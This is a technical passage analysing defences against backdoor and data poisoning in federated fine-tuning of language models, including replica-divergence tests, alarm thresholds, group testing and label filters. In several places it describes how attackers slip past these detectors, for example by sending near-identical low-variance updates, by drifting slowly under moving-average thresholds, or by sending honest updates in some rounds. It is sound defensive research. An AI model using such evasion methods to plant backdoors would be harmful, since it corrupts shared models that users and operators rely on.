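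5. Both replicas move by g + pb on average, so this shared movement cancels when one replica is subtracted from the other. The random variation doesn't cancel. Because the two groups are independent, their variances add up to 2V/n.
6. The server multiplies each average update by a step size η, which multiplies the squared distance by η².

The expected squared distance is therefore

(2η²/n) × [p(1 − p)‖b‖² + p·v_m + (1 − p)·v_h]

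Without an attacker, it would be (2η²/n) × v_h.

Comparing replicas can detect poison only through the uneven distribution of malicious clients among them (step 5). The poison moves every replica by pb on average, and the comparison cannot detect this shared shift. Suppose each replica gets 20 clients and 5% of all clients are malicious, so each replica gets one malicious client on average. If two replicas get exactly one each, the bias moves both by b/20 and adds nothing to the distance between them. If one gets two and the other none, the bias moves them b/10 apart.

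To see the size of the effect, let both kinds of client have a noise variance of 1. The expected squared distance is then higher than in clean training by a fraction p(1 − p)‖b‖²:

| Malicious share of clients | Shift shared by both replicas | Rise when ‖b‖ = 1 | Rise when ‖b‖ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05b | 4.75% | 43% |
| 20% | 0.2b | 16% | 144% |
| 50% | 0.5b | 25% | 225% |
| 80% | 0.8b | 16% | 144% |
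| 95% | 0.95b | 4.75% | 43% |
| 100% | b | 0% | 0% |

The shared shift grows steadily with the number of malicious clients, but the distance between the replicas is largest when half the clients are malicious. With 95% malicious clients, the replicas are no further apart than with 5%, although the shared shift is 19 times as large. When every client is malicious, the poison does not increase the distance between the replicas.

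The backdoor signal that Zhao and colleagues measured also peaked when about half the clients were affected, but for a different reason. The signal fell beyond that point because their estimate of the backdoor's direction became less reliable when few clean clients were left, not because the backdoor itself got weaker.

The noise variance of 1 covers all parameters together, so an honest update typically lies about 1 unit from the honest average. A malicious update with the same noise and a bias of length 3 typically lies about 3.2 units from that average, so a defence that looks for outliers among individual updates could probably detect it without any replicas. With a bias of length 1, the malicious update lies only about 1.4 units away and is harder to detect, but the squared distance between replicas then rises by less than 5%.

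The rise is also smaller when honest clients differ more from each other. If more varied data increase the noise variance from 1 to 4 for both kinds of client, the rise shrinks from 43% to about 11%.

### Group size

Behfar and Mortier remark that, other things being equal, smaller groups make detection easier in expectation, because the extra distance caused by poison is proportional to 1/n. The absolute increase is indeed larger in smaller groups, but the distance between clean replicas grows by the same factor, so the relative increase stays the same.

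Take 5% malicious clients, a bias of length 3, noise variance of 1 and a step size of 1:

| Clients per replica | Expected squared distance, clean | Expected squared distance, poisoned | Difference | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.571 | 0.171 | 43% |
| 50 | 0.040 | 0.057 | 0.017 | 43% |

Small groups would still help if some other source of error stayed the same size, such as rounding when clients compress their updates.

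Group size also affects how often poison raises the distance between replicas, and by how much. With five clients per replica, there is a 60% chance that neither of two replicas gets a malicious client, in which case their distance in that round shows no sign of poison. If one replica gets one malicious client and the other gets none, the expected squared distance is 0.76, 90% above the clean level. With 50 clients per replica, the two replicas get different numbers of malicious clients in most rounds, but a difference of two raises the expected squared distance by only 36%. Small groups therefore produce rarer but larger jumps, which might suit an alarm that responds to a single large jump.

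Overlapping groups don't change the relative rise much either. Suppose two replicas share a fifth of their clients, and each shared client returns the same update for both. Those updates cancel in the difference between the replicas, so the expected squared distance falls by a fifth with or without poison.

### When poison brings replicas closer together

The formula also allows poisoning to make replicas more alike. Compared with clean training, the expected squared distance changes by

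(2η²/n) × p × [(1 − p)‖b‖² + v_m − v_h]

This is negative when v_m < v_h − (1 − p)‖b‖², so poison lowers the expected distance when malicious updates vary less than honest ones and the bias is too small to offset the difference.

An attacker could arrange this by sending nearly identical updates from all the malicious clients. Suppose 40% of clients are malicious and send identical updates with a bias of length 0.5, while honest updates have a noise variance of 1. The expected squared distance between the replicas then falls by 34%, and the attacker moves both replicas by an average of 0.2 units in the chosen direction.

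Behfar and Mortier acknowledge in an appendix that poisoning "does not unconditionally increase divergence". But their introduction says that poisoning "necessarily increases" the expected divergence, and their conclusion says that malicious updates "inevitably" make at least one replica diverge. The theorem supports neither statement. Even when the expected distance rises, the replicas in a particular round may happen to get equal numbers of malicious clients.

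There is some evidence that malicious updates really are more alike. Chen and colleagues argue that honest clients pull a model in various directions because their data differ, while malicious clients share a goal. Their defence, FedGraph, looks for this similarity among the clients in each round:

1. The server calculates the cosine similarity between each pair of updates. This is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
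2. It links every two clients whose similarity exceeds 0.8.
3. It describes each client by its number of links, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to all the others.
4. It groups clients with similar descriptions and ignores the updates of any client outside the main group, which has to contain more than half of all clients.

Chen and colleagues tested FedGraph with 10 clients, up to four of them malicious. In one set of tests on Llama-2-7B, the attacks made the model answer negatively when the input contained a trigger. FedGraph caught 95.5% of malicious updates on average and wrongly rejected 2.3% of honest ones. In the same tests, FreqFed caught only 23% and wrongly rejected about half of the honest updates, although it was one of the defences that worked for Zhao and colleagues when fewer than half the clients had poisoned data. One possible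 reason for the difference is that Zhao and colleagues gave all clients similar data, while Chen and colleagues gave them uneven data.

The models in these experiments predicted ordinary text poorly. Even with FedGraph, their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was about 353, which is very high for a model of this size. Realistic fine-tuning might produce different patterns.

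A high cosine similarity also doesn't prove that malicious updates have less noise. Suppose g has length 1, b has length 3 and is at right angles to g, and every client's noise has a variance of 1. Two honest updates then have a similarity of about 0.5, and two malicious ones have a similarity of about 0.91, because the malicious updates have a larger part in common. In this example, poison would still push the replicas apart. So Chen and colleagues' findings make it plausible that poison sometimes reduces divergence, but don't establish how often.

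Multi-Model Rotation flags only unusually large distances. A defender who knew the normal range well could also treat an unusually small distance as a warning.

### After the first round

The theorem covers one round from a shared start. Behfar and Mortier add that if the same bias persists and the server draws new groups independently each round, the extra squared distance grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The distance itself then grows with the square root of the number of rounds, more slowly than the shift the replicas share, which grows in direct proportion to the number of rounds.

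Take 20 clients per replica, 5% of all clients malicious, a bias of length 3, noise variance of 1 and a step size of 1:

| After | Shared shift towards the attacker's goal | Typical distance between replicas | Typical distance without poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 20 rounds | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

After one round, the distance between the replicas is greater than the distance the attacker has moved them. After 20 rounds, the attacker has moved both replicas by almost twice the distance between them, but they are still only about 20% further apart than clean replicas would be (43% in squared distance). This relative difference does not grow with more rounds.

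These figures unrealistically assume that a replica's current parameters don't affect each client's update. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor signal faded once the model had learned the backdoor. The same effect could make replicas converge. A replica that happened to get more poison early on would soon stop learning from it, while the others would keep learning until they had the same backdoor. The extra distance would then shrink even though the attack had succeeded on every replica.

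An honest client's update also depends on the replica it receives. Once two replicas differ, the same client with the same data will return different updates for them, and the differences may build up. Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to make two copies of a small, randomly initialized image classifier settle on different solutions. The same small changes had much less effect once 0.5% of the training was complete.

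Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, which is generally far more stable. But Kwok and colleagues found that longer pre-training did not always help language models. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of the five tasks, the copies fine-tuned from the last checkpoint had the highest loss barriers between them. They saw signs of the same problem when they fine-tuned OLMo on mathematics questions.

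The formula therefore cannot give the clean distance after 20 rounds, so a defender has to measure it. Alternatively, the defender could reset all replicas to a common average every few rounds. This would stop ordinary differences from building up, but it would also spread any poison from one replica to all of them.

### Detectors that follow each client over time

Behfar and Mortier's second theorem concerns a different approach, in which the server keeps a history of each client and flags those whose updates are consistently unusual. On phones and household devices, such histories may be short because clients often drop out.

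Suppose each client takes part in a given round with probability q, independently of other rounds and other clients. Over T rounds, the number of times the server sees a particular client follows a binomial distribution with a mean of qT. With 20 rounds and a participation probability of 0.2, the mean is four. If the detector needs at least five observations, the probability that it gets too few is

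sum over k from 0 to 4 of C(20, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.63

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k rounds out of 20. The theorem also includes a simpler lower bound, 1 − qT/m, where m is the required number of observations. Here it gives only 0.2, so it greatly understates the problem.

The probability falls quickly with more data:

| Rounds | Participation probability | Chance of seeing a client fewer than five times |
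|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 63% |
| 40 | 0.2 | 7.6% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 1.9% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.6% |

The second part of the theorem estimates how many observations a detector needs. It imagines a detector that looks at each update only along the direction of the bias b and tests whether a client's average there is unusual. If the noise along that direction has variance σ², the number of observations has to be at least

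(z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / ‖b‖²

where z₁ and z₂ depend on the false alarm rate and the chance of detection that the defender wants. For a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, they are 1.96 and 0.84, so (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.8. If the bias is as large as the noise (‖b‖ = σ), the detector needs eight observations, which would take 40 rounds on average at a participation probability of 0.2. If the bias is three times as large, a single observation is enough.

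This σ² covers only one direction, while the noise variance in the first theorem covers all parameters together. In a model with millions of parameters, the noise along any one direction is usually a small part of the total, so a detector given the direction of the bias could need very few observations. But a real detector would not have this information and would have to find a weak signal among millions of parameters.

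Behfar and Mortier conclude that detectors based on client histories fail with high probability when participation is low. The theorem does show that if each client has a 0.2 probability of taking part in a round, a detector that needs five observations of a client will be unable to judge most clients after 20 rounds. But a defender may need to catch only one malicious client to learn that an attack is under way. If five clients are malicious, there is a 90% chance that at least one of them takes part five or more times in those 20 rounds. A malicious client that rarely takes part also has fewer chances to do harm.

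Not every detector that uses past rounds needs a long history for each client. Behfar and Mortier's main example is FLANDERS, introduced in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, 2023) to catch attacks that damage a model's overall performance. FLANDERS predicts each client's next set of parameters and treats a large difference from the actual parameters as suspicious. In its standard form, each prediction uses only the parameters from the previous round. If a client did not take part in that round, FLANDERS instead measures how far the client's parameters are from the current shared model.

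At a participation probability of 0.2, FLANDERS would use this fallback for about 80% of the clients in any round, so it would lose most of the benefit of its predictions. The fallback could also miss a small but persistent bias. However, FLANDERS would still score every client, so this failure is milder than the one in the theorem.

Other detectors keep no client histories. FedGraph compares the clients that take part in the same round. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) describes a simple classifier that checks adapter updates one at a time. The defender trains it beforehand on labelled examples of harmless and malicious updates, so it might miss an unfamiliar attack, but it can check a client's first update. SafeFL, the method in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), uses past versions of the shared model to generate synthetic data for its checks. In tests on an image dataset,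 it could still identify malicious clients when only some clients took part in each round.

Low participation also affects Multi-Model Rotation. With 100 clients, five of them malicious, and a participation probability of 0.2, there is a 33% chance that no malicious client is available in a given round. On average, 20 clients are available, so three replicas with separate groups would get about seven each. The second theorem does not cover whether comparing replicas works under these conditions. By the first theorem, the squared distance would rise by the same proportion as with full participation, which is less than 5% for a bias of length 1.

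## Setting the alarm threshold

A detector that compares models needs an alarm threshold, a level of difference above which the defender treats the models as suspect. The detector will raise constant false alarms if the threshold is too low and miss attacks if it is too high. The right level depends on how much the models would differ if nobody had tampered with their data, and even then they can differ a lot.

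### How much clean models disagree

Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The networks averaged about 86% accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point within a pool. Yet ambiguity, the share of test images on which at least two networks in a pool gave different answers, reached about 50%. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, the networks averaged about 93% accuracy and ambiguity mostly stayed below 20%.

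A defender with three models should expect much less ambiguity than the 50% that a pool of 100 networks can reach. Wherever two networks differ, at least one is wrong, so two networks that each misclassify 14% of the photographs can disagree on at most 28% of them. The larger pool can reach 50% only because it has so many networks, any one of which might disagree.

Language models show the same pattern. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-type models to label texts as toxic or harmless. They trained one kind of model 40 times on the ToxiGen dataset and another kind 20 times on the Jigsaw dataset, changing only the random seed. They dropped the runs that performed noticeably worse than a reference model and tested the rest on four collections of texts. The last column of the table follows from their figures. When three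 models choose between two labels, any disagreement makes exactly two of the three pairs differ, so ambiguity is 1.5 times pairwise disagreement.

| Training data | Models kept | Pairwise disagreement | Ambiguity, all models | Ambiguity, three models (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 35 | 8.3% | 34.2% | about 12% |
| Jigsaw | 16 | 6.9% | 23.9% | about 10% |

A defender who ran three of the ToxiGen models and raised an alarm at every disagreement would get a false alarm on about one text in eight. It is also normal for a single model to disagree with the others. When the 35 models disagreed on a text, typically about five gave one answer and thirty gave the other.

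Most of these texts were hard because they had been selected to challenge classifiers. The reference model for the ToxiGen group scored 83% on ToxiGen but only 58% to 68% on the other three collections. Ordinary text would probably cause less disagreement.

A defender cannot copy a threshold directly from these experiments, because they measured conflicting labels, while Multi-Model Rotation measures distances between parameters and differences in loss. Figures from networks with different starting weights could also overstate the normal disagreement between Multi-Model Rotation's replicas, which all start with the same weights. In Apicella and colleagues' tests on tabular data, varying the starting weights alone caused about as much disagreement as varying everything at once. Model size also matters, because clean copies of small language models are the least likely to converge.

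### How many models it takes to measure normal disagreement

A defender who wants to measure normal disagreement directly has to train clean models. Frohnapfel and colleagues found that a fairly small number can be enough if the models' training data vary. In one experiment, they created artificial data in which half of the test points were impossible to classify, so good models should split evenly on them. 10,000 decision trees trained on the same 8,000 examples, with different settings and seeds, greatly underestimated this disagreement. Just 200 trees came much closer when each was trained on its own random sample of 800 of those examples.

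The same result held for real employment data with 253 trees per method. Trees trained on the same sample disagreed least, and the estimates changed little after the first few dozen trees. On a dataset about criminal reoffending, 500 trees gave an ambiguity of 0.48, compared with 0.52 for a complete list of more than two million good trees.

If a defender's models learn from different clients or shards, the clean reference models should differ in their training data as well as their seeds. Varying only the seed would probably underestimate normal disagreement, and the real system would then raise false alarms from the start.

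Three models give only a rough measure of disagreement on individual inputs. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* describes tests with 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT that judged whether two sentences meant the same thing. The researchers flagged an input when the copies' average probability was close to 50%, or when small changes to the input's internal representation shifted their answers. They repeated this with groups of different sizes, using 500 random groups of each size. A single model left about 40% of its wrong answers unflagged, groups of three left about 25%, and all 100 copies left about 15%. Increasing the group size beyond about ten brought little improvement.

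### Innocent causes of disagreement

Clean models disagree more on some inputs than on others. In several of Apicella and colleagues' datasets, the networks gave stable answers on most inputs, and a smaller group of inputs caused most of the disagreement.

Hard examples are one cause of disagreement between models. A classifier usually turns a probability into a label at a cut-off of 50%, so if one model gives a comment a 52% chance of being toxic and another gives it 48%, they disagree on the label even though their probabilities hardly differ. Gomez and colleagues found that models disagreed more on texts that had also divided human annotators. But the models sometimes disagreed on texts that all the annotators had labelled the same way, so a defender cannot assume that disagreement over an apparently easy text indicates an attack.

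The share of texts that received conflicting labels also varied by topic. In the ToxiGen group, it was about 35% for texts attacking LGBTQ people and about 30% for texts attacking women or men. In the Jigsaw group, racist texts received conflicting labels roughly twice as often as texts attacking women or men.

Rare dialects probably have a similar effect because a model sees few examples of them, although Gomez and colleagues did not measure dialect. Splitting the data would make this worse. If a dataset contains 20 harmless messages in a rare dialect and the defender divides the data at random into 20 shards, about seven shards will contain none of those messages, just as with 20 poisoned examples. Models trained on shards with and without the dialect may disagree about it, much as they would about a trigger.

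In federated training, uneven client data have the same effect. Heilmann and colleagues trained 400 simple models for each of several settings, varying the starting weights, number of rounds and number of clients in each round. They used two census datasets and a collection of handwritten digits, spread unevenly over 20 clients in most tests. When they measured multiplicity on one client's data at a time, the results often fell outside the range for the whole federation, and disagreement was generally higher.

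An average can hide differences between models. One of their charts compares 50 models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The models' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point over all clients together, but by about three points on one client's data. A probe set that resembled that client's data would make the same models look much less alike.

Behfar and Mortier's first theorem also applies when the bias b comes from honest clients with unusual data. Suppose 5% of clients write in a dialect that shifts their updates by 3 units, and every client's noise has a variance of 1. The expected squared distance between replicas rises by 43%, as it would if those clients were attackers with the same bias. A large distance can therefore show that a minority of clients is different, but not that it is malicious.

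### The rule for distances

Multi-Model Rotation has two rules for raising an alarm. Under the distance rule, the server flags any distance between two models that exceeds the round's mean by more than a certain multiple of the standard deviation. This multiple is itself a setting, although Behfar and Mortier present the rule as a way to avoid fixed settings. Their paper's text does not give the multiple's value.

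They also do not analyse how the rule behaves with only a few models. The calculation below, which is not theirs, assumes that one of m models has moved to a distance D from each of the others, which are all a smaller distance d from one another.

1. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and m − 1 of them include the odd model. Their share of all pairs is 2/m.
2. The mean distance is d + (2/m)(D − d), so the odd model's distances exceed the mean by (1 − 2/m)(D − d).
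3. The population standard deviation is (D − d) × √[(2/m)(1 − 2/m)].
4. Dividing the excess by the standard deviation gives √[(m − 2)/2].

The difference D − d cancels, so moving the odd model further away does not make it stand out more. With three models, its distances are always 0.71 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the three distances are 1, 5 and 5. Their mean is 3.7 and their standard deviation is 1.9, so with a multiplier of 2 the threshold is 7.4, and the rule does not flag either distance of 5. If the distances are 1, 500 and 500, the threshold rises to 804, and the rule still flags nothing.

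The odd model has so little effect because it raises several distances at once, which raises both the mean and the standard deviation. The defender can reduce this problem by first averaging each model's distances to all the others. This leaves only m values, and the one unusual value lies √(m − 1) standard deviations above the mean.

| Models | Odd model's pairwise distances, in standard deviations above the mean | Odd model's average distance, in standard deviations above the mean |
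|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 1.22 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 11 | 2.12 | 3.16 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 4.36 |

With a multiplier of 2, the rule for pairwise distances needs more than ten models to flag a single outlier, while a rule for average distances needs more than five. Behfar and Mortier used three models in their main experiments and never more than five.

Real distances are less regular than this. With five models, one of the odd model's distances might be far enough above its others to cross the threshold alone. But three models give only three distances, and the largest of three numbers is at most 1.41 population standard deviations above their mean, so a multiplier of 2 would never produce an alarm. With two models, the only distance equals the mean, so the rule cannot produce an alarm with any positive multiplier.

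A smaller multiplier does not solve the problem for three models. The largest of three unequal numbers is always at least 0.71 standard deviations above their mean, and it reaches that minimum when the two largest are equal. One odd model that disagrees equally with the other two produces this minimum, so a multiplier low enough to flag it would also flag practically every clean round.

Behfar and Mortier report that the server quarantined two models in one three-model run. If this rule triggered the quarantine, the multiplier must have been below 1.41 or the code must calculate the threshold differently, for instance by using distances from several rounds. The rule for probe losses could also have triggered it.

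Even with many models, the rule cannot detect a general rise in distances, because it compares them only within a round. According to the first theorem, poison can cause such a rise by increasing the expected distance between *every* pair of replicas. If all distances in a round double, their mean and standard deviation double too, and so does the threshold. To detect the rise, the defender has to know how large the distances would be in a clean round.

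### The rule for probe losses

Under the second rule, the server compares each model's loss on the probe set with that model's own recent losses. It flags a model whose loss rises above its moving average by more than a threshold based on past variation. This rule does not depend on the number of models. It can also catch an attack that damages all of them at once, which the distance rule may miss.

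A gradual attack can escape a threshold based on a moving average, because the average rises along with the loss. Suppose the loss increases by the same amount every round and the server compares it with the previous ten values. The newest loss is then 5.5 times that amount above their average, and their standard deviation is about 2.9 times that amount. The loss therefore stays about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, however high it climbs. If the threshold were 2 standard deviations above the average, the server would never raise an alarm. Behfar and Mortier do not state the length of their moving average, but they found slow-drift attacks the hardest to detect.

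Losses also normally fall during fine-tuning. If a clean model's loss falls by 0.05 per round, its current loss is about 0.28 below its average over the previous ten rounds. An attack could therefore undo several rounds of progress before the loss rose to that average. A fixed reference, such as the usual loss of clean models after the same number of rounds, would help with both problems.

### Calibrating on clean runs

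A defender can set the threshold by running the whole procedure several times on data known to be clean. Suppose the defender does 19 clean runs and records the largest distance between any two replicas after round 20 of each. If a new clean run comes from the same process, its value is equally likely to take any rank among the 20 values, so it has a 1-in-20 chance of being the highest. Setting the threshold at the highest of the 19 original values gives an average false alarm rate of 5%. A rate of 1% would require 99 clean runs.

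This method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it works with three models or even two. But it has several requirements:

- The clean runs have to match the real one in model, learning rate, number of clients per replica and number of rounds.
- Each clean run needs newly drawn groups of clients, because Frohnapfel and colleagues' results suggest that reusing one sample would make normal disagreement look too small.
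- The data have to be as varied as the real clients' data. By Behfar and Mortier's formula, if the real clients' updates have four times the variance of those in the clean runs, even a clean system will have four times the expected squared distance.
- The data have to be clean. A poisoned calibration run could set the threshold so high that it hides a later attack.

In federated training, the last two requirements conflict. The server cannot inspect its clients' data, and the texts it can inspect, such as a public collection, are probably less varied. It could ask a few trusted clients to take part in calibration, but they may not be typical either. As partial protection against a poisoned calibration run, the defender could do 39 runs and use the second-highest value as the threshold. The average false alarm rate would still be 5% if all the runs were clean, and a single bad run could not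 set an extreme threshold.

Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If a detector has a 5% false alarm rate in each round and the rounds are independent, a clean run of 20 rounds has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Real rounds are not independent, because each replica continues from its previous parameters, but the risk still grows with each round. The defender can avoid this by calibrating on whole runs. For each round of a calibration run, the defender divides the distance by the average for that round in a separate set of clean runs, and records the largest ratio in the run. The defender then sets the threshold on that largest ratio.

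With three replicas per run, 19 clean runs require fine-tuning 57 replicas, and the separate runs for the averages add more. Gomez and colleagues needed hundreds of hours on graphics processors for their 60 fine-tuned models. A company or university can afford this for a small language model, though a volunteer project may not be able to.

Even a well-calibrated threshold will miss weak attacks. Suppose clean squared distances follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation equal to 20% of their mean. For a 5% false alarm rate, the threshold has to be 33% above the mean. If poison raises the mean by 43% and leaves the spread unchanged, the detector catches it about 69% of the time. If poison raises the mean by only 5%, as in the earlier example with a bias of length 1, the detector raises an alarm about 8% of the time, compared with 5% when there is no attack.

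### How many alarms are real

The value of an alarm also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 1% of rounds are poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of them but also raises a false alarm in 5% of clean rounds. Out of 1,000 rounds, 10 are poisoned and the detector catches 9 of them. It also raises an alarm in about 50 of the 990 clean rounds, so only 9 of about 59 alarms, or about 15%, are real.

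In general, if p is the share of poisoned rounds, t the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

p × t / [p × t + (1 − p) × f]

With a detection rate of 90%, this gives:

| Poisoned rounds | False alarm rate | Alarms per 1,000 rounds | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 59 | 15% |
| 1% | 1% | 19 | 48% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 10 | 90% |
| 10% | 5% | 135 | 67% |

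Lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would more than triple the share of alarms that are real if the detection rate stayed the same. In practice, the defender would have to raise the threshold to do this, which would also lower the detection rate.

The defender can reduce false alarms by repeating a suspicious round with new groups of clients. If the two results were independent, 77% of double alarms in the 1% example would be real, but the detector would catch only 81% of poisoned rounds because both checks would have to succeed. The true share of real alarms would be lower than 77% because innocent causes often persist. For example, if clients with an unusual dialect set off the first alarm, they will probably still be taking part in the second check.

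The researchers who tested the 100 copies of BERT set their threshold by workload. They limited the share of inputs sent to a human to the models' error rate plus 15 percentage points, then chose the strictest threshold within that limit. A defender could set an alarm threshold the same way. If they check 200 rounds a month and have time to investigate ten false alarms, they can accept a false alarm rate of about 5%. If each alarm automatically triggered a rollback, the same rate would undo about ten clean rounds a month, so the defender would probably want a higher threshold.

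## Tracing an alarm to clients or training examples

An alarm shows that a model is unusual but not which data caused this, and sometimes there are no bad data to find. Until the defender knows the cause, going back to an earlier checkpoint only delays the problem, because the same poison can enter the next round of training. In federated training, the server never sees the training examples, so it can only look for suspicious clients, while a defender who holds the whole dataset can look for the poisoned examples.

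### From a model to its clients

Behfar and Mortier trace an unusual model back to the group of clients that trained it. Most clients in that group are probably honest, but the groups change every round, so the server can narrow down the suspects by comparing several rounds.

Suppose there are six clients, A to F, and only B is malicious. In each round, the server splits them into two groups of three, trains one model on each group and flags the group whose model looks abnormal. It then clears every client in the other group.

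| Round | Group 1 | Group 2 | Flagged | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | D, E, F | Group 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, D, E | B, C, F | Group 2 | B, C |
| 3 | A, B, D | C, E, F | Group 1 | B |

Three rounds are enough because no two clients have the same sequence of groups. Statisticians call this group testing, and laboratories use it to find infected people by testing pooled samples.

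Elimination can fail if a second client is malicious. B and E are in different groups in all three rounds, so if both are malicious, the server flags every group and clears no clients. Even a defender who knew that exactly two clients were malicious would have three possible pairs left: A and F, B and E, or C and D.

A single false alarm can also make this method fail. If the server correctly flags group 1 in round 3 but also wrongly flags group 2, C remains a suspect alongside B. If it flags only group 2, it clears B and wrongly identifies C as the attacker. B can also avoid detection by sending an honest update in one round, because the server will then find nothing wrong with B's group.

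The example assumes that both models start each round from the same clean parameters. In Multi-Model Rotation, each model continues from its own parameters, so a model that the server flags in round 20 may contain poison from round 5. If 7 of 100 clients train a model in each round, about 30 different clients will have trained it after five rounds and about 77 after 20. Tracing the model back to everyone who trained it would then rule out only about 23 clients.

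More clients also require more results. Finding one culprit among 100 clients takes at least seven yes-or-no results, because six results have only 64 possible combinations. There are about 75 million possible groups of five culprits among 100 clients, so finding the right group takes at least 27 results, even if every result is correct. A server with three models gets at most three results per round, so it would need at least nine rounds.

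Behfar and Mortier specify very little of this step. Their pseudocode includes a function, IdentifyClients, which takes the clients' updates, the models, the groups and the alarms as inputs, but they do not define it or report how often the clients it names are malicious. In their backdoor tests with two or three models, the server's measurements spiked several times, but no confirmed isolation followed. Since the function receives individual updates, a sensible version might use the overlap to shorten the list and then compare the remaining clients' updates directly.

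### Group testing with errors

In *FedGT*, Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023) measured how well group testing can identify malicious clients, using image classifiers rather than language models. They put 15 clients into eight overlapping groups of four and tested all the groups in a single round. To protect the clients' privacy, the server sees only each group's combined update.

The server evaluated each group's model on 100 validation images. It then clustered the groups by this result and by the direction in which their models' parameters varied most, and treated the best-performing cluster as clean. In one set of CIFAR-10 tests, malicious clients labelled horses as deer, and about 9% of the group results were wrong. If such errors were independent, all eight results would be right only 46% of the time, so strict elimination would often fail.

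Xhemrishi and colleagues therefore used probabilities rather than elimination. For each client, they calculated how likely the eight results would be if the client was malicious and if it was honest, allowing for a 5% error rate. With five malicious clients and no defence, the final model labelled 38% of horses as deer. The better of the two versions of their method reduced this to 5%, close to the 4% that a server could achieve by excluding only the five malicious clients.

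The method fails if every group tests positive, because it then flags all 15 clients. It also flags some honest clients with unusual data. Xhemrishi and colleagues ran similar tests on photographs of skin lesions, where the clients' data differed much more, and about 20% of the group results were wrong. With five malicious clients, the version that had worked best on horses and deer excluded too many honest clients. The final model's average accuracy across the diagnoses was 55%, compared with 60% with no defence.

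A server can also tolerate errors by keeping a score for each client over many rounds. *SMTFL* (2025) describes a system that gives every client in a group the same score, based on whether the group's update made the shared model worse. The server removes clients whose scores fall too low and regroups the others so that an honest client does not keep sharing a malicious client's score.

Scoring would help in the example with six clients. Suppose the server randomly splits the clients into two groups of three in each round, and flags the wrong group 10% of the time. Over 20 rounds, it would flag B's group about 18 times and each honest client's group about eight times, so B would stand out. But if each client took part in only a fifth of the rounds, the server would have about four results per client. Low participation weakens this kind of tracing, just as it weakens detectors based on client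 histories.

### Checking labels with models that never saw them

A defender who holds the training data can check each example against models that never trained on it. If an example has the label "negative" but these models predict "positive", the mismatch marks it as suspect. Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, developed a general version of this check for accidental labelling errors:

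1. Split the training data into several equal parts.
2. For each part, train several models on all the other parts, using a different learning algorithm for each.
3. Have these models predict the labels of the examples in the part they did not see.
4. Remove the examples whose labels the models reject, and train the final model on the rest.

A *majority filter* removes an example if more than half of the models reject its label, and a *consensus filter* removes it only if they all do. Suppose there are three models. Each wrongly rejects 10% of correct labels and accepts 20% of incorrect ones, and their errors are independent:

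| Filter | Correctly labelled examples removed | Mislabelled examples kept |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 10% | 20% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| Consensus of three | 0.1% | 48.8% |

Brodley and Friedl recommend consensus filters when data are scarce and majority filters when data are plentiful. On five datasets, filtering significantly improved the final model's accuracy when up to 30% of the labels were wrong.

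Poison is harder to find this way than accidental errors. Random labelling errors have little in common, so a model cannot learn from some of them to predict the others. Poisoned examples are easy to learn because they share a trigger and a label. If there are 250 of them and the defender splits the data into five parts, each model trains on four parts, which contain about 200 poisoned examples. In Lelle's experiments, 25 were enough for a complete backdoor. The models would therefore predict the attacker's label for the poisoned examples left out of their training data, and the check would find no mismatch.

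The check needs models that have seen little or none of the poison, not just models that haven't seen one particular example. In *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008) tried to get such models by dividing the data into small slices. They worked on systems that learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, the system learns to treat it as normal.

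Cretu and colleagues divided 300 hours of network traffic into three-hour slices and trained a "micro-model" on each. Each micro-model then classified every packet in another 100 hours of traffic as normal or abnormal, and the researchers left packets with too many abnormal votes out of the final training set. They sliced the traffic by time because attacks tend to come in bursts, which leaves most slices clean. When trained on uncleaned data, one detection system, Anagram, caught none of the attack packets on three servers. After cleaning, it caught all of them, with false alarms on 0.1% to 0.34% of normal packets.

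The vote works only if enough micro-models are clean. If flagging a packet takes "abnormal" votes from more than 35% of them, the attack must be missing from more than 35% of the slices. When Cretu and colleagues put one attack into every slice and into the data the micro-models were checking, detection fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. They proposed that organisations exchange models of abnormal traffic, since an attacker would find it harder to poison all of them at once. A defender with text from several suppliers could similarly use models trained on one supplier's data to check another's.

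### Label checks for text

*WeDef* (Jin, Wang and Shang, 2022) avoids poisoned labels by training a classifier without any of the dataset's labels. The defender supplies only the category names or a few typical words for each category, such as "good" for positive reviews. The classifier is fairly inaccurate, but it isn't trained to connect a trigger with the attacker's label.

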